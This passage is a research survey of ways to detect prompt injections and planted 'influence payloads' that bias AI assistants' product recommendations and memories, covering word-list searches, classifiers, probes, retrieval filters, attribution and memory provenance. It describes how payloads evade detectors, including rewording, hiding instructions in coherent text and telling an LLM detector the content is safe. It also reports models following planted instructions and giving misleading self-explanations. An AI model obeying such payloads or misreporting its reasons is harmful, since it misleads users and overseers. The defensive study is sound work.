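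Microsoft published search queries for security teams that want to find "Summarize with AI" links like those it traced to 31 companies. The input is the links in an organization's email, Teams messages or record of clicks. The search has three steps:

1. Keep the links that lead to an assistant, such as Copilot or ChatGPT.
2. Extract the prompt stored in the web address.
3. Flag the link if the prompt contains "remember", "memory", "trusted", "authoritative", "future", "citation" or "cite".

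Microsoft reproduces seven of the promotional prompts with the names removed. The search would flag all seven, because six contain "remember" and the other contains "memory". This is weak evidence of how many prompts the search misses, because the word list describes prompts that Microsoft had already found.

Suppose a health charity's newsletter has a button that opens an assistant with a prompt to summarize an article about memory loss. The search would flag this harmless link because the prompt contains "memory". But it would miss a link from Tessel's maker whose prompt requests a summary of a review and adds that the user prefers Tessel from now on, since that contains none of the seven words. Microsoft warns ordinary users about "always" and "from now on", but its queries include neither. Adding them would catch this link, but it would also flag more harmless ones, and somebody could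 still avoid detection by changing the wording again.

The search also doesn't open the linked page, so a link with an innocent request for a summary would pass even if the page contained the payload. A match shows only that a link arrived or that somebody clicked it, so an investigator still has to check whether the assistant saved anything. But the method takes few resources and should work reasonably well against companies that all copy their prompt from the same free tool.

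### Classifiers that learn what attacks look like

A trained classifier replaces the word list with patterns learned from labeled examples. It scores each text between 0 and 1, and the software blocks any text that scores above a threshold. If most of the attacks in the training data use the same few phrases, the classifier can do well in training by recognizing them.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five classifiers on 113 harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks, then tested them again with those words removed. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly flagged a prompt.

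| Classifier | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts with trigger words | Same prompts without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns give the fairer comparison, because the ordinary prompts differ from the others in more than their trigger words. Removing the trigger words cut false alarms by 30 points for ProtectAI-v2 but only 11 for Lakera Guard, which evidently also reacted to something else in those prompts. FMOPS and Deepset flagged most harmless text regardless of its content.

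False alarms can also bias recommendations. If a classifier withholds an honest review of a rival because the reviewer describes how to override the motor's safety switch, the assistant compares the machines without that review, and Tessel may gain.

Li and colleagues found a similar shortcut in models trained to resist injections without a separate filter. They gave a Llama 3 model two harmless exam questions in one prompt. After training with a method called StruQ, the model refused the second question in 90% of cases, up from 4% before the training, and the first in 6%. According to the researchers, the model learned to distrust whatever comes late in the prompt because attacks in the training data tend to appear there.

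### Confident misses

Developers usually choose a classifier's threshold on one set of examples and then use it on all inputs. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, June 2026) tested what happens when the attacks change. The study covered ProtectAI-v2, two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model asked to judge whether a text contains an injection. Biswas set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard collection, then kept it fixed. The table shows the share of attacks missed.

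| Detector | Injections typed as prompts | Scams and misinformation in documents | Changed tasks in documents | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 54.8% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 13.6% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 53.2% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 1.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 83.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 31.2% | 46.7% | 80.5% | 8.1% |

All four detectors were good at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. They missed most changed tasks, which are instructions inside a document to do something different but inoffensive, such as answering in emoji.

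Biswas also measured the detectors' confidence when they missed attacks. Severity is the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's reported probability of an attack. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and every kind of attack with enough misses to measure. It could not have been lower than 0.97, because the classifiers' thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028 and any miss had to have a p below the threshold. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the average p on missed attacks was lower still, at roughly 0.001 to 0.007. Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not recover these attacks, because the detectors gave them probabilities near zero.

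A further experiment suggests why. When Biswas placed harmlessly worded instructions inside ordinary documents, ProtectAI-v2's average score fell from 0.523 for the instructions alone to 0.070. The added length did not cause the drop, since the score was 0.600 with 600 characters of neutral padding around the instructions and 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 scored the instructions close to zero with or without a document. A request to favor Tessel hidden in a sensible review of vacuum cleaners is also harmlessly worded and surrounded by coherent text.

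The miss rates don't cover a request like that. Biswas took the document attacks from a benchmark called BIPIA but left out several of its categories, including instructions to recommend a book, reasoning that a detector is arguably right to give them a low score. In an earlier run with all the categories, the detectors had scored attacks and harmless documents about the same. So the study treats the instructions that most resemble influence payloads as harmless. That is defensible when a user wants a book recommendation and nobody profits from the answer, but not when a seller wrote the instruction.

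### Asking a language model to read the page

Qwen2.5-7B missed 80.5% of the changed tasks even though it could tell them apart from harmless documents fairly well. The usual measure of that ability is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text, with ties counting as half:

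AUROC = P(attack's score > harmless text's score) + ½ P(equal scores)

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.91 on changed tasks, so it generally ranked attacks above harmless text, but its threshold was in the wrong place. ProtectAI-v2 reached only 0.42, which is worse than guessing, and no threshold could have made it effective. When Biswas reset ProtectAI-v2's threshold to allow 1% false alarms on these documents, the detector missed 99.3% of the attacks.

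A language model that checks text for injections can also follow instructions in that text. Biswas added a line to about 210 malicious inputs telling the detector that the content was safe. Qwen2.5-7B's miss rate rose from 70.8% to 80.9%, while ProtectAI-v2's fell from 68.1% to 18.6% because it is a classifier and treated the line as another sign of an attack.

Pulipaka and colleagues use language models to locate injected instructions as well as detect them. Their scanner reads a document before the assistant does, reports whether it contains an injected instruction, and quotes the words that begin and end the instruction. The software can then remove the payload and keep the rest, so the assistant can still use a long contract that contains one planted line.

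The localization score is the share of attacked documents in which both phrases quoted by the scanner resemble the attack's true beginning and end, with a similarity above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best scanner, Google's open model Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 on average across 900 documents. It detected at least 99.9% of the attacks in each of the three collections and raised no false alarms. Locating attacks proved harder than detecting them. For example, gpt-oss-20b detected 94% to 97% of the attacks but located only 64% to 75%. The 0.5 threshold is also lenient, so deleting the text from the first quoted phrase through the second might leave part of the instruction behind.

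These are the best results for any detector of planted text in this section, but the task was comparatively easy. The researchers inserted payloads from 20 fixed templates, all of them explicit instructions, such as fake profile updates hidden in a page's code and demands to disregard earlier instructions. A scanner told to look for instructions could also find a planted comment that tells the assistant to remember Tessel, but an invented sales figure falls outside what it was told to look for because the figure isn't an instruction.

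### Probes on the model's internal activity

Each layer of a model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers instead of on the text. It could detect an injected instruction because the model may process the instruction differently from ordinary content, even when the difference doesn't show in its answer.

Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes on six models. For each of 125 documents, they recorded the activations with no injection, with an injection at the end, and with an injection at a random place. They averaged the activations across the query's tokens, reduced them to their main directions of variation, and trained a classifier to separate injected documents from clean ones. The best single-layer probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, depending on the model. Middle and later layers worked best.

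A probe trained on one model is nearly useless on another unless the models' activations are aligned, because two models can represent the same thing along different directions. When the researchers only reduced both models' activations to a shared set of main directions, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. After they also rotated one model's activations to line up with the other's, the AUROC rose to between 0.74 and 0.85 for nearly all pairs of models. Probes trained directly on the target model reached 0.77 to 0.88 in that comparison, so alignment recovered most of the lost performance.

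Anyone who changes models will probably need to train a new probe or at least align the old one to the new model. Probing also requires access to the model's activations, which a company that uses a model through an online service normally doesn't have.

### Present, noticed or obeyed

A high AUROC doesn't show what a probe has learned to recognize. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, October 2026) compared five ways of reading a model's internal state, using 2,000 attacks on each of two open models and 1,000 harmless inputs. It sorted the attacks by whether the model's answer visibly followed the injected instruction. The table gives the AUROC for attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed, each measured against the same harmless inputs.

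| Method | What it reads | Qwen3.6-35B: succeeded / failed | Gemma-4-26B: succeeded / failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | The model's state at the end of the prompt | 0.64 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.98 |
| J-Lens | Attack-related concepts in the model's state | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.79 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention drawn away from the user's task | 0.95 / 0.69 | 0.89 / 0.64 |
| Role probe | How far outside text resembles a system instruction | 0.82 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
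| Exposure probe | Signs of exposure to an injection, just before the answer | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.62 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection leaves a strong trace of recognition, and that this recognition also helps the model reject it. A subtler injection leaves a weaker trace and does more harm. Attention Tracker is better at detecting successful attacks, probably because a model has to draw on the injected text to follow it.

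They cite a separate study with a similar result. A probe trained to detect injections reached an AUROC of 1.000 at detection but only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed. A probe trained to predict success reached 0.953.

Some of the difference could come from the wording of the attacks. To get enough successes on Gemma, the researchers replaced 234 failed attacks with stronger versions made from a single recipe, and these make up 41% of the successful attacks on that model. A method that reacted to the recipe would therefore seem good at finding successes. On Qwen, the stronger versions account for only 7% of successes and the pattern is the same, so the recipe is unlikely to explain all of the difference. Gupta and Tembey also cite earlier work in which probes had partly learned to recognize which dataset a text came from, and did much worse on datasets they weren't trained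 on.

Attention Tracker seems the most promising of the five for influence payloads, since it comes closest to measuring influence. But in its tests, an attack counted as successful only if the answer visibly complied, so one that tilted the answer slightly toward Tessel would have counted as a failure. A product comparison also requires the model to pay close attention to outside pages, so heavy attention to Tessel's page might mean only that the page was informative. Neither problem rules the method out, and it would be worth testing on biased recommendations.

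### Deciding which pages reach the model

A planted page can't affect an answer if the assistant never reads it. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, a November 2026 paper, put a filter between the search engine and the model. For each page that a search returns, the filter computes three numbers: relevance to the query (r), signs of search spam such as repeated keywords (a), and resemblance to an instruction (i). It combines them into a risk score:

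s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

The function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, and the training data determine b and the five weights. The products ar and ir let the filter weigh spam cues and instruction-like wording differently when a page closely matches the query. The filter goes through the top 100 results in order, skips any page whose score exceeds 0.973853, and stops when it has kept ten. The researchers chose that threshold to catch as many planted pages as possible while skipping at most 0.5% of clean ones in a calibration set.

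They tested the filter with 300 queries about scientific claims. For each query they built four planted pages, each using a different trick to rank well, such as stuffing the title with search terms or copying a relevant abstract. Without the filter, the planted page was among the ten pages given to the model 94% of the time under a standard keyword ranking. The filter cut this to 16%, and it achieved similar reductions under two other ranking methods. It wrongly held back 0.59% to 0.65% of clean pages, a little over the intended limit, and ordinary search quality hardly changed.

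Neither the instruction score nor the spam score was enough alone. Filtering on the instruction score alone let the planted page through in 42% of cases. Filtering on the spam score alone stopped planted pages as well as the full filter did, but it badly damaged ordinary search results. Payloads phrased as questions were the hardest to stop, and under one ranking method, half of the pages with question-like requests about sentiment got through.

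The filter's training data included all four page tricks, and nobody tried to design a page that would beat it. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether keeping pages out prevented harm, using 104 cases and two small models. Even without the filter, they could not confirm that any injection had worked, so the study shows that fewer planted pages reached the model but not that the filter prevented bad answers. They excluded opinion manipulation from the study. A well-written page that praises Tessel on false grounds would have a low instruction score and perhaps no spam cues.

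### Following the publishers

The maker of Tessel could also pay an agency to publish hundreds of favorable articles under different names. Each might pass every check so far. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, also from November 2026, looked for that kind of operation on three Chinese content platforms by studying accounts instead of articles. Their tool, GEOHunter, works in five steps:

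1. **Seed.** The researchers paid an agency for two articles about a company they had made up, which gave them two accounts that certainly publish paid promotion.
2. **Mine.** A language model reads the titles of an account's other articles and lists the brands they seem to promote.
3. **Vet.** The tool keeps only specific names that are rare in ordinary writing, since a search for a famous brand would return thousands of innocent accounts.
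4. **Search.** It searches each platform for those names and collects the accounts that used them in titles.
5. **Judge.** It accepts a recently active account that promotes several clients, shares titles with another account, or posts about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. Accepted accounts go back to the mining step.

GEOHunter accepted 3,755 accounts. The researchers analyzed 1,985 of these and attributed 466,357 promotional articles to them. A person labeled a sample of accounts without seeing these signals. By those labels, 92.3% of the accounts the rule accepted belonged to the network, and the rule accepted 92.3% of the accounts that belonged. The sample had only 72 accounts, all from those the searches had already found. The researchers estimate that on Bilibili, the main platform, the searches reached about 66% of the accounts that such searches could reach.

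The accounts had almost no human audience (the median one on Bilibili had nine followers), but AI assistants cited their pages. Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants shopping-style questions and traced the 1,580 pages that the answers cited. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of those pages. The share rises to 20% if it includes every page that named the promoted client, but some of those pages are genuine coverage.

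In a second set of 334 answers, assistants named the network's client in 52% and the category's leading brand in 68%. Those figures don't show that the articles caused the mentions, because clients that published more were not named more often, and some also have independent coverage. The case of one bicycle brand is more suggestive. The network ran 1,185 articles on the brand, many of which called it the one king above four queens, and Baidu's assistant repeated that hierarchy in two of three runs.

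Publication patterns also persist when the wording changes. In March 2026, a national television program exposed the trade, using ranked product lists as its example. Such lists fell from 50% of the network's articles on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, as other formats replaced them. A classifier trained on ranked lists would have become much less useful within months, but the accounts kept copying titles and posting about the same clients in the same weeks.

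GEOHunter can't detect a lone comment under a review or a false claim on Tessel's own site. It could also mistake independent reviewers for a network if they all covered a small brand on the day of a launch. It identifies unlabeled promotion, which may be factually accurate, so its results don't determine what counts as manipulation rather than persuasion.

### False alarms when bad pages are rare

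Suppose 1 page in 10,000 contains a payload, and a detector catches 95% of those pages while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Among a million pages, 100 are bad and the detector catches 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless pages, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are true is:

95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%, or about 1 in 106

A person reviewing the alarms would read about 105 harmless pages for each page that contained an injection. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on only about eight pages per million in their web archive. At that rate, about 1 alarm in 1,300 would be correct.

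Raising the detection rate to 100% barely helps, because harmless pages produce nearly all the alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half of the alarms correct. Requiring a second detector with the same error rates to flag the page too would have a similar effect if the two detectors' mistakes were independent, but classifiers that react to the same trigger words tend to flag the same harmless pages.

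Small tests can't show that a false alarm rate is low enough. Even if Pulipaka and colleagues' scanner raised no false alarms on 900 harmless documents, the same as the number of attacked ones, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 0.4%, which would mean more than 40 false alarms for each bad page.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the filter does with a flagged page. SearchInject replaces the page with the next result, so an occasional mistake does little harm to the searcher. But a small publisher whose pages the filter keeps rejecting loses a lot, and Zhou and colleagues note that an average error rate can hide this. GEOHunter makes false alarms easier to avoid by searching for rare client names before it judges anything. When it then applied its rule to the recently active accounts on Bilibili, it accepted about two thirds of them.

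### When there is no instruction to find

Tessel's claim that 50,000 households bought its product last month is ordinary advertising if it is true and an influence payload if the company invented it. The words are the same either way, so a classifier or scanner that is given only the page must score both versions the same. A probe has the same limit, because identical text produces identical activations unless the model has other information that bears on the claim.

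A command is different because it can be recognized from the text itself, and the training labels reflect this. Pulipaka and colleagues trained their probes on documents with and without an order to save a memory, and SearchInject's instruction score was trained on the attack instructions in a benchmark. Neither set of examples would train a detector to flag a sales figure. Gupta and Tembey cite a benchmark for web-browsing agents on which existing detectors did much worse when the attacks contained no explicit instruction.

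To judge the sales figure, a detector needs facts from outside the page, such as sales records or the history of the account that published it. A scanner with a search tool could look for them, but it might then read other pages the same company planted.

Developers could also train a probe on effects instead of commands. They would run the assistant with and without each of many pages, label the pages that changed the recommendation, and train the probe to recognize the model's internal state when it reads those pages. Such a probe might detect an invented sales figure, but it would also flag an honest review that gave the assistant a good reason to change its recommendation.

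## Detecting a bias in live answers and stored memories

Someone investigating why an assistant recommended Tessel to a real user has less information than a laboratory tester, who knows that Tessel is the target and has the same pages without the planted comment. The investigator doesn't know which brand, if any, somebody wanted to promote, or which pages they altered. The investigator also usually has only one answer to examine, while measuring a bias takes hundreds.

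Most research on prompt injection is about attacks with goals other than biasing recommendations. Of the 37 attack papers in Wang and colleagues' survey, 17 describe attacks meant to hijack a model's task or actions, six describe tampering with a score, and only one describes tampering with a ranking. Most methods for checking live answers therefore come from related problems, such as tracing the source of a wrong fact.

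### Removing one source and asking again

If the software saved everything the assistant read, an investigator can ask the question again with one source removed. If Tessel loses first place whenever a certain review page is removed, that page influenced the recommendation.

With ten sources, the investigator needs one set of runs with all ten and one set for each removal. At 50 runs per set, the total for one question is:

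(10 + 1) × 50 = 550 runs

Fifty runs per set are enough to detect only large effects. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% takes about 356 runs per set, or 3,916 in total, before correcting for the ten comparisons. A company might pay for that many runs after a complaint, but not for every answer.

Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, reduced the cost by reading a model's probabilities instead of counting its answers. This requires a model that reveals the probability of each possible next token. The influence of a source is the change in those probabilities when the source is missing:

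influence of source i = KL(P(answer | all sources) ‖ P(answer | all sources except i))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical. One pass through the model replaces each set of runs, so a question with three sources takes four passes.

Guo used this to detect an attack in which one planted source leads the model to a wrong answer, and the model then cites a different, trusted source for it. The check flags an answer if the cited source was not the most influential one. The attack produced 13 such answers in 100 questions when the planted source contained an explicit instruction, and 13 in another 100 when it didn't. The check caught ten of the 13 with an instruction, with a false alarm rate of 6%, but only six of the 13 without one, with a false alarm rate of 15%. It missed the other seven because the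 cited source had the most influence.

The check did much worse on models whose honest citations often named a source with little influence. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 28% to 45% of their honest answers that cited a source. All of Guo's questions had a right answer, so these rates don't show how well source removal would detect a biased recommendation.

### Honest pages also change answers

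A page can have a large effect because it is informative. When Paeng replaced one honest review of the target earbuds with one of another brand's earbuds, the target's hit rate in Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 54% to 28%. The other brand never reached the top two, so it did not take the target's place.

When the review contained an injected instruction, the hit rate in Opus was 8%, and replacing the review would have raised it by 20 points. The honest review had a larger effect, 26 points. An investigator who ranked pages by effect size would therefore have been more suspicious of the honest version, because effect size measures a page's influence and not whether it was manipulated.

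A more precise test changes less of the page. The investigator can delete only the comment and keep the review, or replace the page with a plain list of the facts it contains. If Tessel keeps its place when only the facts remain, those facts are enough to explain the recommendation, although someone still has to check that they are true. If Tessel drops, its earlier place was probably due to the wording or a hidden instruction.

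Finding no effect doesn't rule out a planted source either. Two planted pages might make the same claim, so removing only one changes nothing. The model might also have learned during training to favor the brand. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that there is still no reliable way to verify whether retrieved text governs an answer.

### Changing the request instead of the sources

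*Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for language models that grade answers. The grader sees a question, the true answer and a submission, and decides whether the submission is correct. In the attack, the submission only rewords the question. GPT-4o accepted 95.8% of these non-answers.

To detect the attack, the researchers had the grader judge each submission again with an irrelevant word, such as "Penguin", in place of the true answer. A correct submission passes only the first time, while a successful attack passes both times. They measured detection on 600 questions with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The score was 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.998 for o1, a stronger OpenAI model, but only 0.56 for the older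 GPT-3.5-turbo.

Product comparisons have no true answer to replace, but an investigator could change the user's requirements instead. If Tessel is the loudest machine and the assistant still recommends it to someone who wants the quietest, the recommendation doesn't depend on what the user needs. This test would miss a payload that promotes Tessel only when it is a plausible choice, which is when a weak bias has the most effect. Liu and colleagues did not test recommendations.

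### Tracing the passages behind an answer

Passage attribution estimates how much each passage contributed to an answer that already exists. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, base their estimate on attention weights, which are numbers inside a model that determine how much it draws on each earlier token as it processes the next one. Their method works in three steps:

1. It gives an open model a random 40% of the passages, together with the answer.
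2. It scores each passage by the average weight of its five most heavily used tokens, because most tokens in an influential passage contribute little.
3. It repeats this 30 times with different random selections, averages the scores and names the five highest-scoring passages.

The table compares AttnTrace with three other methods on a small Llama model. Precision is the share of flagged passages that the attacker had planted.

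| Method | Hidden instructions: precision | Time per answer | False facts: precision | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 s | 0.96 | 8.5 s |
| Try each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 s | 0.87 | 1.8 s |
| Remove each passage in turn | 0.17 | 192.1 s | 0.24 | 32.5 s |
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 2.2 s | 0.74 | 0.9 s |

Removal probably did badly because several planted passages supported the same answer. The test with false facts had five planted passages per question, so four remained after each removal. Guo's experiment had only one planted source, and removal identified it as the most influential source in every successful attack that Guo measured.

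The investigator doesn't need access to the assistant model's internals. When the small Llama model traced GPT-5's answers to specific passages, removing those passages cut the attack's success rate from 60% to 0%.

AttnTrace starts from an answer that someone already knows is bad. Every answer has five highest-scoring passages, so for an unbiased recommendation it would return five legitimate passages. Most of the tests involved wrong answers. In the one case study of an influence payload, AttnTrace located the hidden instructions that a paper had used to manipulate an AI-written review, but one case is too few to estimate a detection rate.

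Attribution can also help decide what to inspect. DataSentinel, a detector of injected instructions, flagged every harmless text when the input was long. When it examined only the passages that AttnTrace identified, its false alarm rate fell to 6%, but it missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the type. Because it looks for instructions, it would still miss a false claim such as an invented sales figure.

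In a long conversation, the planted comment may affect a summary the assistant writes early on, and that summary may then affect the recommendation. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces the answer to the text it relied on, then traces that text to its own sources. With one small Qwen model, this raised the share of true sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%.

### Asking the same questions every week

A company can also ask a fixed set of shopping questions at intervals and check whether the answers drift. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures in money how much a seller's wording sways an AI shopper, suggests that auditors could use such measurements to learn which cues affect which models and to monitor changes. The paper tests true, plausible sentences rather than injected instructions, and acknowledges that sellers could use the same measurements to write more effective listings.

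Drift has many innocent causes, including a new model version, a price cut or a good new review. Asking each question twice, once with saved pages and once with a live search, helps narrow down the cause. If Tessel rises both times, the assistant has probably changed. If it rises only with the live search, the cause is in the search results, which might include a planted page or better evidence.

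The company should compare each week with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous week. A brand that gains one point a week may never produce a significant weekly change, but after ten weeks it has gained ten points. Frequent testing also causes false alarms. Checking 20 brands every week at the 5% significance level would produce about 52 a year even if nothing had changed:

20 × 52 × 0.05 = 52

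Fixed questions can miss a bias if none of them is close to its target. They also can't detect a note in one user's memory unless the company asks them in that user's account.

### Comparing many users

The assistant's provider has far more answers than any individual investigator. Suppose the provider compares 10,000 conversations in which the assistant read the review page with 10,000 similar ones in which it did not. If Tessel comes first in about 30% of answers, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is only about 1.3 percentage points.

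The provider loses this advantage if it looks only at Tessel's overall rate. If 1 conversation in 100 includes the planted comment and the comment adds ten points, the overall rate rises by 0.1 points. Detecting that rise would take about 3.3 million conversations in each period. The provider therefore has to group conversations by the pages the assistant read or the memories it used, which requires detailed records of what users do.

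Such groups also differ in other ways. For example, people whose assistants read a review of machines for pet owners are more likely to have pets, and Tessel may suit them. Source removal can test whether the page itself caused the difference, so comparing users is most useful for choosing which pages to test.

Microsoft's investigation of "Summarize with AI" buttons shows the value of pooling data. A single link looks like a convenience, but researchers saw a clear pattern when they looked at dozens of similar ones. However, they compared the links, not the answers users received.

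### Scanning answers for advertising

An advertisement detector needs only the finished answer, so it could run on a user's own device. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 44,727 answers created for a 2025 research competition. The competition had two tasks, inserting advertisements into answers and detecting them. *TeamCMU at Touché* (2025) describes an entry that pitted a system for inserting advertisements against one for detecting them.

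The answers without advertisements came from four AI search products, including Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. The organizers made the answers with advertisements by having language models insert promotions for real products. Heineking and colleagues then used newer models and asked for subtler wording to simulate advertisers trying to avoid detection. The hardest advertisements to detect mentioned the product in passing and gave factual reasons for it. The table shows the share of advertisements that each of three detectors found.

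| Detector | Original advertisements | Subtle, factual advertisements from newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labeling each token | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| MiniLM, comparing pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, using word lists | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The best detector wrongly flagged only about 10 of the 4,316 test answers without advertisements. But nearly a third of all the test answers contained an advertisement. If only 1 answer in 1,000 did, about 31% of the answers the detector flagged would actually contain one.

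These results don't show that the detectors would find an influence payload's effect, because a model inserted each advertisement into a finished answer, leaving a promotional passage to recognize. A planted comment can instead change which products the assistant compares, what order it lists them in and which drawbacks it mentions. Training on this collection could even make detectors more likely to miss such changes, because if a planted page had biased one of the original answers from the search products, that answer would have been labeled as free of advertising.

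### Recording where a memory came from

A stored note that the user prefers Tessel looks the same whether it came from the user or a web page. The two cases differ in provenance, meaning where the note came from and how it reached the memory store. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a system that records with each memory which agent created it, how it arrived, that agent's trust level at the time, and every later change.

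The system has to record where a memory came from when it writes the memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a web page and saves a note about it in its own words. Weeks later the note looks like the agent's own work, and inspecting its text doesn't reveal that it came from the page. *MemLineage* (2026) addresses this by signing each entry and recording which entries the model derived from which others, so a summary of an untrusted page remains linked to that page.

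Judging a memory by its content is less reliable. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a confident-sounding injection can earn high trust that way, and proposes a limit based on origin:

trust in a memory = min(trust in its origin, trust in its content)

If a stranger's comment rates 0.1 for origin and 0.9 for content, the memory gets 0.1, however convincing it sounds.

Provenance records can misattribute text if their categories are too coarse. A company's "Summarize with AI" button puts its prompt in the user's turn, so a system that distinguishes only users from web pages would record the company's claim as the user's own. It would need a separate category for text that a link filled in. A separate memory manager that receives only the conversation has a similar problem, because its input doesn't show that the assistant's answer repeated a line from a document.

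### Review by the user and approval before saving

Users can judge some memories better than any detector, since they know whether they ever preferred Tessel. Microsoft advises them to review their saved memories, delete entries they don't recognize, and consider clearing the memory after clicking a questionable link. It also says users who suspect a problem wouldn't know how to check for it or fix it. Even those who find their saved memories may not remember whether they once mentioned a brand, and they might mistake a false note about a dust allergy for a reasonable guess by the assistant.

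If the software asks for approval before saving a note, the user can check it while they still remember the conversation. The request would help most if it showed the exact note and its origin. A user who learns that the assistant is about to record a preference for Tessel because of a comment on a review page will probably refuse. To keep such requests rare, the software could ask only when the information did not come from something the user typed. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a stricter defense that labels each entry with its origin and admits only verified entries.

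### Deleting a memory and repeating the test

Source removal also works on memories. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, start from a harmful result and repeat the task without each retrieved memory in turn:

influence of a memory = harm with all memories − harm without that memory

Harm is 1 if the bad result occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The method combines this score with a second one that measures how much a memory contradicts similar memories, then deletes the memories with the highest combined scores.

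One of the two tests is close to a biased recommendation. An agent shopped in a simulated store, and planted memories led it to buy one company's product when the user wanted a toothbrush. In the other test, planted memories made the agent give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against GPT-4o after each method deleted the same number of memories.

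| Memories deleted | Toothbrush purchases | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 70.0% |
| Random ones | 87.3% | 74.0% |
| Those with the most influence | 48.3% | 32.0% |
| Those with the highest combined score | 0% | 0% |

Planted entries made up 15% of the memories in the shopping test and 20% in the other. When their share rose to about a quarter, the method failed, and the attacks still succeeded in 86.7% and 60% of cases after the deletions. With so many planted entries, removing one left others that produced the same result, and the planted entries no longer contradicted their neighbors.

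The method also depends on someone noticing the harm. Buying the attacker's toothbrush is easy to notice, but a single recommendation for Tessel isn't, and an investigator who doesn't know the target can't tell which answers to count as harmful. To test a suspected bias, the investigator could ask the wedding-present question many times, then delete the note and repeat the runs. A third set of runs with a harmless memory deleted instead would show how much any deletion changes the answers. Testing every entry in a store of 50 would take 2,550 runs, with 50 for each deletion and 50 for the full store, so it makes sense to start with entries that came from web pages and links.

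Deleting a true preference would also change the recommendation, so the user still has to say whether the note is correct. If it is false, deleting it may not be enough, because later memories can contain copies of it. In their benchmark, Yang and colleagues identified the original planted entries by comparing the memory store before and after the session in which the agent read the payload. A system that keeps such snapshots could restore the earlier one, but it would lose any genuine memories saved since. The repeat test then shows whether the bias is gone.

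### Asking the assistant to explain itself

Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant why it made a suspicious recommendation and what its references are. This takes little effort and sometimes works. In a case Tang and colleagues describe, DeepSeek-R1 first chose a product for its three-layer construction. After the researchers added a false "Amazon's Choice" label to a worse product, the model chose that one and listed the label among its reasons, so a user who read the explanation would have known to check the label.

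Some evidence suggests that models can report where their answers came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four open models a one-sentence document and a factual question, then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Between the answer and that second question, they removed or replaced the model's internal record of the document. None of the models changed its report. When they instead replaced the record of the question and answer with one from a run that had used a different document, the report changed to match that other run every time.

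The reports therefore depended on traces of how the model had produced the answer, rather than on rereading the document. But Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the original report was the expected one, and they don't claim that such reports are accurate in general. Choosing between "document" and "own knowledge" is also much easier than identifying which of twenty pages changed the result of a close comparison.

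*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives reasons to doubt a model's explanation of its own answer. The model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without information about how that process worked, and the result may be coherent and pleasing to the user but misleading. In Paeng's experiment, for example, Opus nearly always stated that it would judge the target fairly, but then hardly ever recommended it.

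Citations can also mislead. In Guo's tests without an attack, source position affected citations: the model cited the second source in about 25% of answers and the first in 6%. When the planted source contained no instructions, the model gave the attacker's answer to 68% of questions, and in 13% it also cited the trusted source the attacker had chosen. A user who followed that citation would have found a genuine document that didn't support the answer, and would not have found the planted page.

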